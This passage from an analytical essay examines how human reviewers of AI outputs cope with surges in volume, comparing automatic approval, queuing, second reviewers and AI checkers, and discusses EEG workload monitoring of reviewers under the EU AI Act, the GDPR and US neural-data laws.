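Suppose outputs normally arrive at 40 an hour, but the rate jumps to 100 for two hours. One output in 20 contains an error, so the surge brings 200 outputs and ten errors. A single reviewer who keeps up has 36 seconds per output, which is 40% of their normal time. Based on the invented results above, that reviewer would catch about 59% of the errors.

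| Response to the surge | Errors released | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer speeds up | 4.1 | No delay or extra staff |
| The reviewer slows to 53 an hour and software approves the rest | 5.5 | No delay or extra staff |
| The reviewer slows to 53 an hour and the rest wait | 1.6 | A backlog of 93 outputs |
| A second reviewer takes half the outputs | 1.6 | Two extra reviewer-hours |
| The organisation holds hurried approvals for a second check | At least 0.7 | About 3.5 extra reviewer-hours, and every approval is late |

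Automatically approving the surplus outputs releases more errors than letting the overloaded reviewer skim everything. A workload index would still show an improvement, because the reviewer would be back at a comfortable pace. Automation can be safe if it checks the surplus outputs instead of just approving them. A separate AI checker that caught 84% of errors in the 93 surplus outputs would match the unhurried reviewer. The organisation would have to measure the checker's catch rate with planted errors, and a checker built on the same model as the original system may miss the same mistakes. Where a law or policy requires a person to review each output, even a good checker can't replace the reviewer.

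**Slowing the queue** works only if delay is harmless. When the surge ends, 40 outputs an hour still arrive and the reviewer can check 53, so the backlog of 93 takes about seven hours to clear. That delay may be fine for insurance claims but not for urgent medical messages. The reviewer may also rush if they can see the backlog, so it's better to show them only the next few outputs.

**Adding a second reviewer** avoids the delay, but someone has to be available at short notice. The queue is probably a better trigger than EEG here, since it shows a surge as soon as it starts. The two reviewers should usually split the outputs. If both hurriedly checked all 200, they would together release about 1.7 errors if their misses were independent, and probably more in practice because people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

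**Withholding release** is the safest choice when an error could injure someone and the outputs can wait. The figure of 0.7 holds only if the second check catches 84% of the remaining errors, which is optimistic because someone has already missed them. The organisation could hold only the riskiest outputs, such as those that mention a drug dose.

Software can also make each check easier, much as the radar display did for the students. It can put the source passage next to a claim or do the arithmetic, and leave the decision to the reviewer. Hiding outputs or passages that seem unimportant is riskier, because the reviewer then can't catch errors in them.

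An unreliable workload reading is more acceptable as a trigger for bringing in a second reviewer than for switching on automatic approval. A false alarm wastes an hour of someone's time in the first case, but in the second it lets through errors that the first reviewer would have caught. Hamann (2026), in *Windows into the mind*, warns that reliable and valid EEG monitoring of pilots "may not be as easy as it seems", so for now a reading should trigger only additional checking.

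### Is workload an emotion under the AI Act?

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. It is separate from the postponed rules on human oversight.

The Act doesn't mention mental workload. Its examples of emotions include happiness, anger and shame, but physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The European Commission's guidelines allow systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*.

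Workload seems closer to fatigue than to anger, so an index that estimates only workload is probably allowed. This is an inference, though, and the non-binding guidelines interpret "emotion" broadly enough to include attitudes. Using the same EEG data to label a reviewer "frustrated" or "unmotivated" would probably be illegal. Stress is especially doubtful. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the exception for medical and safety uses doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout, so an employer would need legal advice before copying CODA's stress measure.

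Most AI review could not rely on the safety exception, which covers protecting life and health but not protecting property or preventing fraud. It might therefore apply to checking drug doses but not insurance claims.

The ban may still apply if a less conspicuous measure replaces EEG. The AI Act defines biometric data as data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and Freshfields, another law firm, says this includes typing patterns and body movements. Pupil size and gaze would probably count too.

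Even a system outside the ban may face strict rules. The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or monitor their performance. A system that reassigns outputs when a reviewer seems overloaded could easily fit that description. If it did, the employer would have to assign a person to oversee it from December 2027.

### Data protection and neural data

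The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to workload readings whether or not the AI Act bans the system. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. A workload index doesn't need to identify anyone, so it may not involve biometric data as the GDPR defines it, even if it does under the AI Act's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the relationship between the two definitions is unsettled. Raw EEG could still count as health data if an employer used it to draw conclusions about a person's health.

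Readings without this extra protection are still personal data. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices. It treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop the analysis. It also stressed that employees are in a subordinate position.

Consent is a weak legal basis for monitoring workers. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and an employee who fears losing shifts or a promotion may not feel able to refuse. An employer that relies on another basis must still show that it needs the data. Comparing predictions made with and without sensor data is therefore useful legally as well as scientifically. If queue length and response times alone predict missed errors just as well, it's hard to argue that EEG is necessary.

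Some American states have also begun to regulate neural data. In 2024, California and Colorado extended their privacy laws to cover information obtained by measuring nervous system activity, which clearly includes EEG. California's law covers employees of the businesses it regulates and lets them limit some uses of sensitive data, but it doesn't ban workplace EEG. Colorado's law doesn't apply to people in their role as employees. In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

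### For and against continuous monitoring

The best argument for continuous monitoring is that limits set in advance can't allow for a reviewer's bad night's sleep. Readings could also give workers evidence that their quota is too high, for example if measured workload climbs every afternoon across a whole team. A manager may take that evidence more seriously than complaints.

But nobody has yet shown that workload readings predict a reviewer's missed errors well enough to justify such an intrusion. The readings would still look authoritative after something went wrong. Suppose a system labels a reviewer "inattentive" on 20% of outputs, and the labels are unrelated to missed errors or to each other. For any missed error, there is still about an 89% chance that at least one of the last ten outputs, including the one with the error, has that label. An investigator looking for someone to blame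 would nearly always find support for blaming the reviewer, even if the real cause was a deadline the employer set.

People who know that a low reading can count against them will also try to avoid one. They might keep their eyes on the source document without reading it, or slow down on easy outputs to look diligent. The readings would then become less accurate just as the employer began to depend on them. Medication, eye conditions and neurological differences could also produce unusual readings in someone who checks outputs well, and that person might have to disclose a diagnosis to defend themselves.

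Some of these problems have partial remedies. The system can show readings only to the reviewer, delete the raw data at the end of each shift, and give managers only team averages. A written agreement with workers' representatives can rule out using readings in appraisals or disciplinary cases. But an employer that controls the equipment can later change the rules, and reviewers have little way to check whether it has. Because the evidence of any benefit is weak, limits set in advance are better for most organisations.

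### Why a short test with volunteers is easier to justify

A test ends after a few days. Volunteers can leave without risking their jobs, and the researchers can remove names and report only group results, so a wrong reading affects an average instead of someone's pay. The test can still benefit everyone, because a limit of 53 outputs an hour also protects reviewers who never wore a sensor.

Even volunteers can feel pressure to take part. In the experiment by Aricò and colleagues, an ethics committee approved the study and every student gave written consent. But the students attended the school that hosted the simulator and helped to run the research, so some may have felt they ought to agree. The same could happen if a manager asks a team of eight for volunteers, since everyone will notice who declines.

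It is therefore better for an outside team to recruit the reviewers, ideally from several employers, and to keep the individual results. Before reviewers agree to take part, the team should tell them that some outputs will contain planted errors, without saying which ones or how many. It should also promise in writing that the employer will never receive any reviewer's catch rate, because that figure could harm a reviewer's career more than an EEG recording could.
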